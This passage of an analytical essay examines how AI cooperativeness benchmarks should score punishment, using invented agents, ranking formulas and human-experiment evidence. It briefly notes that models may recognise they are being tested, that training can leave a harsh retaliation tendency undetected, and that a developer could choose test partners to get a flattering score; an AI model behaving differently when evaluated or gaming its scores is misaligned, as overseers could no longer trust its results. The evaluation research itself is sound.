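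The benchmark also arranges its results into two kinds of portrait, which its designers present as descriptions of agents, not measures of quality. The first uses the Big five personality traits. Milder retaliation raises an agent's Agreeableness, while excessive retaliation, or punishing on weak evidence, raises its Neuroticism. The second draws on social exchange theory, which explains relationships by what people give and receive. It has a separate heading for norm enforcement, based on evidence such as how often an agent punishes, what it gives up to do so, and whether the target behaves differently afterwards. Under that heading, an agent that punishes a lot simply counts as an enforcer. The change in the target's behaviour is the most useful of these facts for deciding whether punishment should raise or lower a score, but the score for the game with fines doesn't include it.

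### What funders and researchers want a measure to separate

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such measures, asks for more than a cooperation rate can provide. It regards punitiveness as helpful or harmful depending on context, and it tells applicants that work on propensities must take exploitability into account. It distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas. The foundation wants propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some agents try to exploit others.

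This rules out the constant cooperator as the ideal, and therefore the plain cooperation rate as the measure, since only the constant cooperator can be sure of 100 percent. There is also a conceptual reason to agree with the practical argument about deployment. If cooperativeness means acting so that all parties can gain, giving a defector 50 points and keeping none isn't cooperative.

Requiring an agent to resist exploitation doesn't determine whether fining others should raise or lower its score, because an agent can resist exploitation without fining anybody, as tit-for-tat does. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli lists 27 properties that might predict how interactions between AI agents turn out, and punishment falls under several of them. Third-party sanctioning is the extent to which an agent upholds norms and institutions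 by sanctioning others. Exploitability covers whether the agent protects itself or imposes costs on those who exploit it. Spite comes under positional preferences, and threats of harm under coerciveness. Tilli doesn't say which properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed.

Tilli proposes that researchers separately study how a property affects the outcomes of interactions and measure how much of that property an agent has. For punishment, this would mean recording how an agent punishes without calling it good or bad, and using experiments on groups to determine the sign. This fits the evidence from people, because the same fine helps some groups and harms others. But anyone who needs a single score now would still have to decide whether punishment raises or lowers it.

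Tilli also doubts that the games are good evidence. Small changes in a game's framing can alter a language model's choices, and the classic games probably appear in its training data. Models may recognise that they are being tested. An agent that is not very good at pursuing goals may also cooperate for no strategic reason, which could falsely reassure people. Affonso's study addresses some of these concerns by naming the moves with neutral, randomly chosen letters. Affonso also planned versions with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale, so it is still unclear how much the rankings depend on wording.

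The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how conflict between advanced AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale, so it is especially interested in agents that punish too much. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center, lists punitiveness among the tendencies to measure, along with making large threats and escalating conflicts. Taylor adds that a measure must distinguish punitiveness from "desirable behaviors like norm enforcement or deterrence". On this view, even people mainly concerned with conflict should not score all punishment negatively.

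Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* states more explicitly that agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour. It proposes reducing spite, including vengefulness, which it defines as valuing harm to wrongdoers for its own sake. An agent that punishes a norm violation to prevent the next one isn't vengeful. Training spite out of an agent may lead others to offer it worse deals because they no longer fear it. The Center expects this effect to be small, partly because other agents often won't know how spiteful their counterpart is. Training an agent on a score that penalised all punishment would carry the same risk with less benefit, because it would also discourage deterrence.

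### Too harsh, too lenient

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure whether a model punishes in proportion. It uses short scenarios in which somebody has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification. In one, a knight has sworn to obey a ruler and then breaks one of the ruler's rules. The model, as the punisher, chooses a punishment that is too harsh for the harm, proportionate, or too lenient.

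They included this game because they think an important part of cooperation is choosing punishments that encourage others to cooperate without inflicting excessive costs. A punishment that is too lenient may not deter, and one that is too harsh does more damage than deterrence needs. The best severity is therefore somewhere in between, so a score that only rises or only falls with severity can't reflect it.

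Nearly half of the 786 scenarios in their final dataset are about punishment, partly because these were easier to produce than prisoner's dilemmas. A language model wrote 400 punishment scenarios, and 74 percent of them passed the checks, compared with 34 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas. But their version of the ultimatum game removed punishment. A responder who rejected an offer got nothing while the proposer kept their share, because the researchers found it hard to write convincing stories in which the proposer also lost out.

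A "proportionate" punishment can mean one that matches the harm done or one just large enough to deter, and the two standards call for different fines in the public goods game. When D gives nothing instead of 20 tokens, the other three players lose eight tokens each. A fine of eight points takes 24 tokens from D, which equals their total loss. That fine is proportionate by the standard of Chan and colleagues, but deterrence requires only five points. Anyone testing for punitiveness has to state which standard they use.

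Severity is also only indirect evidence of vengefulness. Taylor proposes comparing several tests meant to measure the same tendency, varying their wording slightly, and looking for cases where they give the wrong answer. Taylor also asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If it does, a developer who follows the Cooperative AI Foundation's advice on exploitability could unintentionally produce the trait that the Center on Long-Term Risk fears.

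The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how training could leave a tendency to punish harshly undetected. Agents might learn to cooperate because each would answer a single defection with permanent retaliation. Nobody defects, so nobody retaliates, and training never penalises the agents for their harshness. A test that pairs these agents with one another would also find only cooperation. Their harshness would show only against an opponent that defects once and then tries to make peace.

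## How the sign changes a score and a ranking

In a total averaged over 24 games, an agent's fines hardly matter, but in a shorter score they can decide which agent comes first. The six agents below are invented, so we know exactly how they behave. $C$ is the share of its tokens that an agent contributes in the standard public goods game, and $P$ is how often it fines a defector when it has the chance. The score gives punishment half the weight of contributing:

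$$S = C + s \times 0.5 \times P$$

The sign $s$ is +1, 0 or −1. The table gives each agent's score under each sign, with its rank in brackets.

| Invented agent | C | P | Plus | Zero | Minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 (2nd) | 0.95 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) |
| Enforcer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.30 (1st) | 0.90 (2nd) | 0.50 (3rd) |
| Non-punishing conditional cooperator | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.80 (4th) | 0.75 (3rd) | 0.70 (2nd) |
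| Indiscriminate punisher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 (3rd) | 0.60 (4th) | 0.30 (4th) |
| Punishing free-rider | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.65 (5th) | 0.25 (5th) | −0.15 (6th) |
| Quiet free-rider | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 (6th) | 0.15 (6th) | 0.15 (5th) |

The enforcer gives 18 of its 20 tokens and fines four out of five defectors. It ranks first if punishment adds to its score, second if the designer leaves punishment out, and third if punishment subtracts from its score. In the last case it ranks below the conditional cooperator, which gives three fewer tokens every round.

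Lower in the ranking, a plus sign on $P$ helps an agent that few people would call cooperative. The indiscriminate punisher fines contributors and defectors at the same rate, 0.60, but $P$ includes only the fines on defectors. With a plus sign, the indiscriminate punisher moves above the conditional cooperator, which gives more and hardly fines anyone.

Oddly, when punishment has a minus sign, the punishing free-rider falls to last place, below a free-rider that doesn't punish and contributes even less. It could return to fifth just by not fining other free-riders, without contributing any more tokens.

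### When two agents change places

Let $w$ be the signed weight, which is +0.5, 0 or −0.5 in the table. Two agents A and B tie when $C_A + wP_A = C_B + wP_B$. Solving for the weight gives

$$w = \frac{C_B - C_A}{P_A - P_B}$$

For the enforcer (A) and the unconditional cooperator (B), this is 0.05 divided by 0.80, or 0.0625, so any larger weight puts the enforcer first. A weight of 0.1, which a designer might intend as a small adjustment, is enough to put the enforcer at the top of the ranking.

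Between −0.5 and +0.5, the order changes at four points.

| Signed weight | What happens as the weight rises past it |
|---|---|
| −0.21 | The enforcer overtakes the conditional cooperator |
| −0.13 | The punishing free-rider overtakes the quiet free-rider |
| 0.06 | The enforcer overtakes the unconditional cooperator |
| 0.30 | The indiscriminate punisher overtakes the conditional cooperator |

Designers who disagree about the sign can therefore get the same ranking, since weights of −0.1 and +0.05 both produce the order in the zero column. Two positive weights can also produce different rankings. A weight of 0.2 puts the conditional cooperator above the indiscriminate punisher, and a weight of 0.4 puts it below.

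The thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the formula holds for any pair. A smaller weight is enough to swap two agents' ranks when they are closer in how much they contribute and further apart in how much they punish. The enforcer and the punishing free-rider punish equally often, so the enforcer stays 0.65 ahead whatever the weight or its sign.

A small difference between two agents is also hard to measure. If each contribution were a yes-or-no decision, a tester would need about 220 decisions from each agent for the 0.05 gap between the enforcer and the unconditional cooperator to be twice its standard error. With fewer, the tester might not know which agent contributes more, let alone what weight would give them equal scores.

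### Subtracting fines on contributors

A designer who likes the plus but not the indiscriminate punisher's third place could subtract $A$, the rate at which an agent fines contributors:

$$S = C + 0.5\,(P - A)$$

The indiscriminate punisher's two rates cancel, so its score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If the other five agents never fine a contributor, they keep their scores from the plus column. The correction would also matter for real models, since some of the Qwen models that Teo tested fined high contributors more heavily than low ones.

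The punishing free-rider benefits from this rule and now ranks fourth, with a score of 0.65, ahead of an agent that gives more than twice as many tokens. The rule doesn't count its punishment against it because it punishes the right targets, even though it would be a legitimate target itself. Such an agent is plausible, because the dispositional free-riders in Weber and colleagues' experiments fined low contributors about as readily as the cooperators did.

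The usual definition of antisocial punishment, which compares the target's contribution with the punisher's, may not solve this problem. Suppose the defectors in the test give five tokens each, the same as the punishing free-rider. All its fines then count as antisocial, so its $P$ becomes 0, its $A$ becomes 0.80, and its score drops to −0.15, which is last place, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Whether that result seems fair depends on whether a free-rider is entitled to fine another free-rider. The evidence on deterrence can't settle that, because the fine deters equally well whoever pays for it.

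Both versions also assume that contributing helps the group. In Abbink and colleagues' game with a harmful pot, contributing makes everyone poorer, but the rule would still give full credit for the fines that pushed people to contribute.

### Scoring what the group gains

A tester can also ignore whom an agent fines and score it by its effect on the group's earnings. The tester puts each agent in a group with three fixed partners for ten rounds and compares the group's earnings with what the same partners would have produced alongside an agent that gives nothing and never fines.

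The result depends on the partners, so the tester has to specify them. In the table below, two partners always give 20 tokens. The third either always gives 20, gives nothing until someone fines it and 20 from then on, or always gives nothing. Every fine is five points, enough to deter a full free-rider, and destroys 20 tokens. To keep the sums simple, the invented agents' own contributions stay constant, only these agents can fine, nobody retaliates, and contributors keep contributing even when fined.

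| Change in group welfare over ten rounds (tokens) | Third partner contributes | Third partner reforms when fined | Third partner never reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| Enforcer | 108 | 193 | −52 |
| Conditional cooperator | 90 | 119 | 70 |
| Indiscriminate punisher | −288 | −188 | −288 |
| Punishing free-rider | 30 | 115 | −130 |
| Quiet free-rider | 18 | 18 | 18 |

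When the enforcer plays with the partner that can reform, its own 18 tokens a round add 108 to the group's total over ten rounds. Because it fines at a rate of 0.80, the partner free-rides for only 1.25 rounds on average and contributes for the other 8.75, which adds 105. The one fine subtracts 20, leaving 193.

The enforcer ranks first in that group, second when there is nobody to fine, and fourth when fines don't change the free-rider's behavior. This rule can therefore give it as many different ranks as changing the sign did, but a reader can now check why. However, a tester who reports only one of the three columns has in effect chosen the sign, and a developer who wanted a flattering result would know which partners to pick.

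The middle column also puts the punishing free-rider one token ahead of the unconditional cooperator, although the free-rider gives 14 tokens fewer each round. That order is correct for the group's total, because a single well-placed fine is worth a lot of contributions. But it is a strange way to rank the agents' cooperativeness, and it shows that a measure of an agent's effect can't also serve as a measure of its character.

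Under this rule, an enforcer's score also depends on what its partners would have done anyway. An enforcer that is valuable in a group without one does slight harm in a group that already has one. If one of the steady contributors already fined the free-rider in the first round, the enforcer's fine in that round would be wasted. It would cost 16 tokens on average, and the enforcer would score 92, compared with 114 for the unconditional cooperator.

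Group welfare also doesn't show how earnings are divided. The unconditional cooperator scores 114 with the partner that never reforms, even though that partner collects 7.6 tokens a round from the cooperator's contributions and gives nothing back.

Finally, the result for a group is noisy, as Alsobay and colleagues found with people. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because repeating a game with them is cheaper.

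### Penalising only the excess

Many people who want a minus are worried about excessive punishment, not all punishment. They could subtract only the fines that go beyond what deters the target, or that hit a target who has already reformed:

$$S = C - 0.5\,X$$

Here $X$ is the rate of excessive fines. Suppose the rate is 0.10 for the enforcer, which is sometimes slow to notice that a target has reformed, and 0.40 for the punishing free-rider. The indiscriminate punisher's rate is at least 0.60, since fining a contributor deters nothing. The scores are then 0.95 for the unconditional cooperator, 0.85 for the enforcer, 0.75 for the conditional cooperator, 0.30 for the indiscriminate punisher, 0.15 for the quiet free-rider and 0.05 for the punishing free-rider.

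Under this compromise, punishment can only lower a score, so the unconditional cooperator can never lose its lead. A strong reciprocator would object that the rule may excuse enforcement but never gives credit for it.

It is also hard to say when punishment becomes excessive. A five-point fine deters a full free-rider who is certain to receive it, but not one who expects to escape it half the time. The fine is wasted if two other players impose the same one, and the punisher can't know in advance whether they will.

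A rule that penalises harshness could penalise leniency as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a propensity differs from an ability in this respect. More ability never makes an agent worse at a task, but both too much and too little of a tendency can. They replace the usual rising curve with a hill. An agent with propensity $\theta$ does well on a task if $\theta$ lies in an "ideal band" between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

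$$p(\theta) = K\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $a$ sets how steep the sides are, and $K$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. For example, let $\theta$ be the number of points an agent assigns to a player who gave nothing. Four points are a natural lower limit because they cancel the free-rider's gain. Eight could be the upper limit because they take as much from the free-rider as the other players lost. If the basic steepness is 1, their formula gives a steepness of 1.65 for a band this wide, and the scores are as follows.

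| Points assigned | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

On this curve, ignoring a free-rider scores about as badly as punishing one very harshly. Defenders and critics of punishment disagree about whether ignoring a free-rider should score zero, so the curve moves their disagreement from the sign of punishment to its lower limit. Somebody who wants no penalty for leniency can remove that limit, and the score then only falls as punishment gets harsher.

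Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer without knowing, so how well it would fit punishment is unknown. For the traits they tested, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and adding measures of ability improved the predictions further.

Judges may disagree about where to place the limits. Romero and colleagues used one language model to write test questions, each with an intended acceptable range on a seven-level scale, and had another estimate the range without seeing the first model's answer. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5 percent of about 8,400 questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2 percent. That agreement is good enough to tell a mild fine from a severe one, but not to separate five points from six.

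### Reporting punishment without a total

A designer can also decline to choose. The report would then list $C$, $P$, $A$ and $X$ side by side and leave out $S$.

Only four of the 15 pairs formed by the six invented agents change order between punishment weights of −0.5 and +0.5. A reader who accepts a weight in that range can still conclude that the enforcer and the conditional cooperator are each more cooperative than either free-rider. The reader can't tell which agent comes first, because the top two are one of the four pairs that change order.

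There is a good conceptual case for separate numbers. Romero and colleagues treat cooperativeness, a preference for joint outcomes, and competitiveness, a preference for relative advantage, as separate traits, and note that an agent can be high on both or on neither. A fine in the standard game touches both at once. Each point leaves the punisher two tokens better off relative to the target, and the group four tokens poorer until the target reforms. Squeezing that into a single trait hides whichever half the designer was not thinking about. (Their battery of 28 propensities has no entry for punishment, so a tester would have to add one.)

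Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add a practical reason to distrust totals. A single summary number changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark, as a cooperation rate changes with the opponents.

But reporting scores separately can produce a long list, and *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* suggests that a long list may be no more useful than a short one. The researchers gave language models descriptions of real players from earlier public goods games, had them simulate new games, and compared the simulated group earnings with those of 250 groups of people. On a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as another sample of people would come, simulations with no description scored −1.0, those with every available trait (up to 30) scored 62.5, and those with a single trait did just as well, at 65.5.

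That trait was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others free-ride or a conflict breaks out. Knowing how people withhold therefore helped most in predicting what a group earns, so a report that covers fines but not withholding may leave out the more useful number. This evidence is about simulated people, and using descriptions from one kind of game to simulate another sometimes gave worse predictions than using no descriptions.

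The main weakness of a report without a total score is that its readers will combine the separate scores themselves. A leaderboard has to sort agents by something, and sorting by contributions gives punishment a weight of zero. A buyer choosing between the enforcer and the unconditional cooperator has to decide how to weigh the punishment column. A developer who trains an agent on the results usually needs a single number.

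### What the score is for

Someone choosing an agent to deal with strangers mostly wants to know how much an exploiter could take from it. Scoring punishment as a zero or a minus is misleading for that purpose because it ranks the unconditional cooperator first. A plus ranks the enforcer first, but by the tie formula, the conditional cooperator, which resists exploitation by withholding, overtakes the unconditional one only if the weight is above 2, four times the weight in the example. Fines are therefore a poor measure of resistance to exploitation, and it would be better to measure directly what a permanent defector earns against each agent.

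People who want to prevent severe conflict have reason to look at an agent's worst behavior. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists punitiveness with spitefulness and sadism among the malicious traits it studies in language models. An average can hide excessive punishment. If one agent always assigns five punishment points per defector and another assigns zero or ten with equal probability, both average five, but only the second ever punishes excessively.

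Rare cruelty is even harder to find. An agent that punishes savagely in one conflict out of 500 has about an 82 percent chance of never doing so in 100 test conflicts.

Even for this purpose, subtracting points for all punishment goes too far, because the Center on Long-Term Risk also wants AI systems to be able to deter others. Of the rules above, penalising only excess punishment suits both aims best, as long as the tester provokes the agent and looks at its harshest response.

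The choice of sign matters most when the score becomes a training target, because the weights then act as incentives. If punishment counts as a plus, the conditional cooperator would raise its score by 0.25 by contributing everything and by 0.45 by fining every defector it meets. Training that favors the easiest improvement may well teach it to fine defectors before it teaches it to contribute more.

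Rewarding each fine instead of the rate would be worse, because the agent would earn the most among defectors who never reform. An enforcer that fines a free-rider once and reforms it would earn one reward, while one whose fines never work could earn ten in ten rounds.

A minus sign creates the opposite pressure. The punishing free-rider and the enforcer could each add 0.40 to their score by no longer fining others. If all the enforcers stop, the next generation of agents may be unable to deter anyone.

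Rewarding punishment may also have side effects on a model's character. The Center on Long-Term Risk groups a model's traits into bundles, which it calls personas, and uses them to reason about how a trait learned in one setting shows up in others. If a readiness to fine free-riders comes in the same bundle as an enjoyment of harming them, rewarding the readiness could also strengthen the enjoyment. This is a hypothesis worth testing.

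### When punishers have something to gain

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested what happens when people earn something by punishing. One player could keep $20 or share it with a receiver, and a third player could fine the first whether or not they shared. In the one-shot version, the receivers' expected earnings imply that about 58 percent of people shared when there was no punisher, 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, and 49 percent when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing.

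In a repeated version with 668 people, the bonus was only five cents, but it changed what punishers did.

| Share of players they punished | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Players who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Players who shared | 8% | 23% |

People shared less when punishers were paid, even though paid punishers made sharing slightly more attractive in money terms. If these rates applied to a $10 fine, keeping the money would have left a player $5.70 better off than sharing when the punisher was unpaid, and $5.10 better off when the punisher was paid. These figures don't support the explanation that people shared less because paid punishers fined so many of those who shared. The drop also came in the first round with paid punishers, before they had fined anyone.

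The researchers then removed the wrongful punishments in a version with 994 people, programming the supposed punisher to fine everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Sharing rose over the eight rounds but stayed lower among people who thought the punisher was paid. The researchers argue that a bonus makes it hard to read a fine as a judgment on the target, and that people start to see the game as one in which everybody looks after themselves. In a separate survey, 72 percent of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53 percent of those who imagined an unpaid one.

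Sharing did go up when the rules let punishers act only against people who kept everything, and it went up more with paid punishers than with unpaid ones.

Applying this to AI training is an inference, since the experiments involved people and cash. An agent trained with a score that rewards fines would be in a similar position to a person paid to fine. If other players knew about that training, they might read its fines as a habit left over from it rather than a judgment on their behaviour, and cooperate less. But the agent may no longer be pursuing a reward when it meets them. The other players may also know nothing about its training, which matters because people in the experiments reacted to being told about the bonus, not to the bonus itself.

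The bonus also rewarded any punishment, fair or unfair. A score that adds fines on defectors and subtracts fines on contributors is closer to the version that restored cooperation. But that version had a rule, known to everyone, that made unfair punishment impossible, while a training penalty only makes it less likely. The experiment is therefore a better argument for publishing and enforcing limits on what AI agents may punish than for a minus sign in a score.

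The study also suggests that asking people what they want may not reveal which conditions would earn them the most. When 399 prospective receivers could choose their conditions, 42.5 percent chose a paid punisher, 33 percent no punisher and 24.5 percent an unpaid one. Most of those who chose a paid punisher picked the severe kind, with which they could expect $4.73, nearly a fifth less than the $5.84 they could expect with no punisher.

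### Whether people accept AI enforcers

A fine can work only if people see it as legitimate, so the right sign may also depend on whether people think a machine is entitled to enforce fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, expected people to reject this role for a language model and see it as a tool that should accept whatever it is offered.

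A representative sample of about 1,500 Americans rated how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible split of ten units in the ultimatum game. For some participants, the responder was a person, and for others it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report what they thought the norm was instead of their own preference.

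People did not rate rejections by a language model significantly differently from rejections by a person, either overall or for any of the 11 splits. The largest gap was for rejecting an offer of nothing, which people rated 0.11 lower for the model on a scale from −1 to 1. That gap is not significant after correcting for 11 comparisons, but ratings for the most unfair offers were all lower for the model, so people may rate its rejections of such offers slightly lower.

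In a companion survey of about 1,150 people in the United Kingdom, Niszczota and Antoniou asked about a language model that divides money when the recipient has no say. Respondents rated the model's choice as less appropriate than a person's in eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one. People seem warier of a machine that sets the terms than of one that turns down somebody else's unfair terms.

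Behaviour with real money points the same way. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design of Jordan and colleagues' trust experiment with bots in some of the roles. A punisher could give up a quarter of its money to halve the money of someone who had refused to share. Another player then decided how much to entrust to the punisher.

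| Extra trust gained (percentage points) | By a person | By a bot |
|---|---|---|
| For punishing somebody who refused to share | 21 | 19 |
| For sharing | 54 | 45 |

Bots gained about as much trust as people did by punishing, but significantly less by sharing. The result for punishing makes it hard to defend giving punishment a minus sign on the grounds that people resent being policed by machines. As with Jordan and colleagues' punishers, though, the people deciding whom to trust had not been fined themselves.

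People will follow a rule set by an AI system when nobody enforces it. In Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, 977 Americans watched 20 coins worth ten cents each disappear at one per second, and could stop the process at any time to keep what was left. The rule was to wait for a signal before stopping, which cost those who obeyed $1.20. When they believed ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 percent obeyed, compared with 63.9 percent when they believed a person had. The rule was harmless and easy to understand, so we can't infer how people would react to a fine from ChatGPT for breaking it. But the result does suggest that an AI agent might often get people to comply by stating a norm, before it fines anyone.

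All this evidence comes from one-off online decisions, mostly by Americans, and rejecting an offer is a milder act than fining somebody in a group. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the enforcement works, as the receivers who chose the expensive punishers showed.

Makovi and colleagues also found that a person who punished somebody for refusing to share with another person gained 21 points of trust, but one who punished a refusal to share with a bot gained only five. People were less likely to punish a refusal to share with a bot (27 percent, compared with 48 percent for a refusal to share with a person). An AI agent that fines people for free-riding on other people may be fairly welcome, but one that fines them for free-riding on other AI agents would be enforcing a norm that many people don't yet hold.
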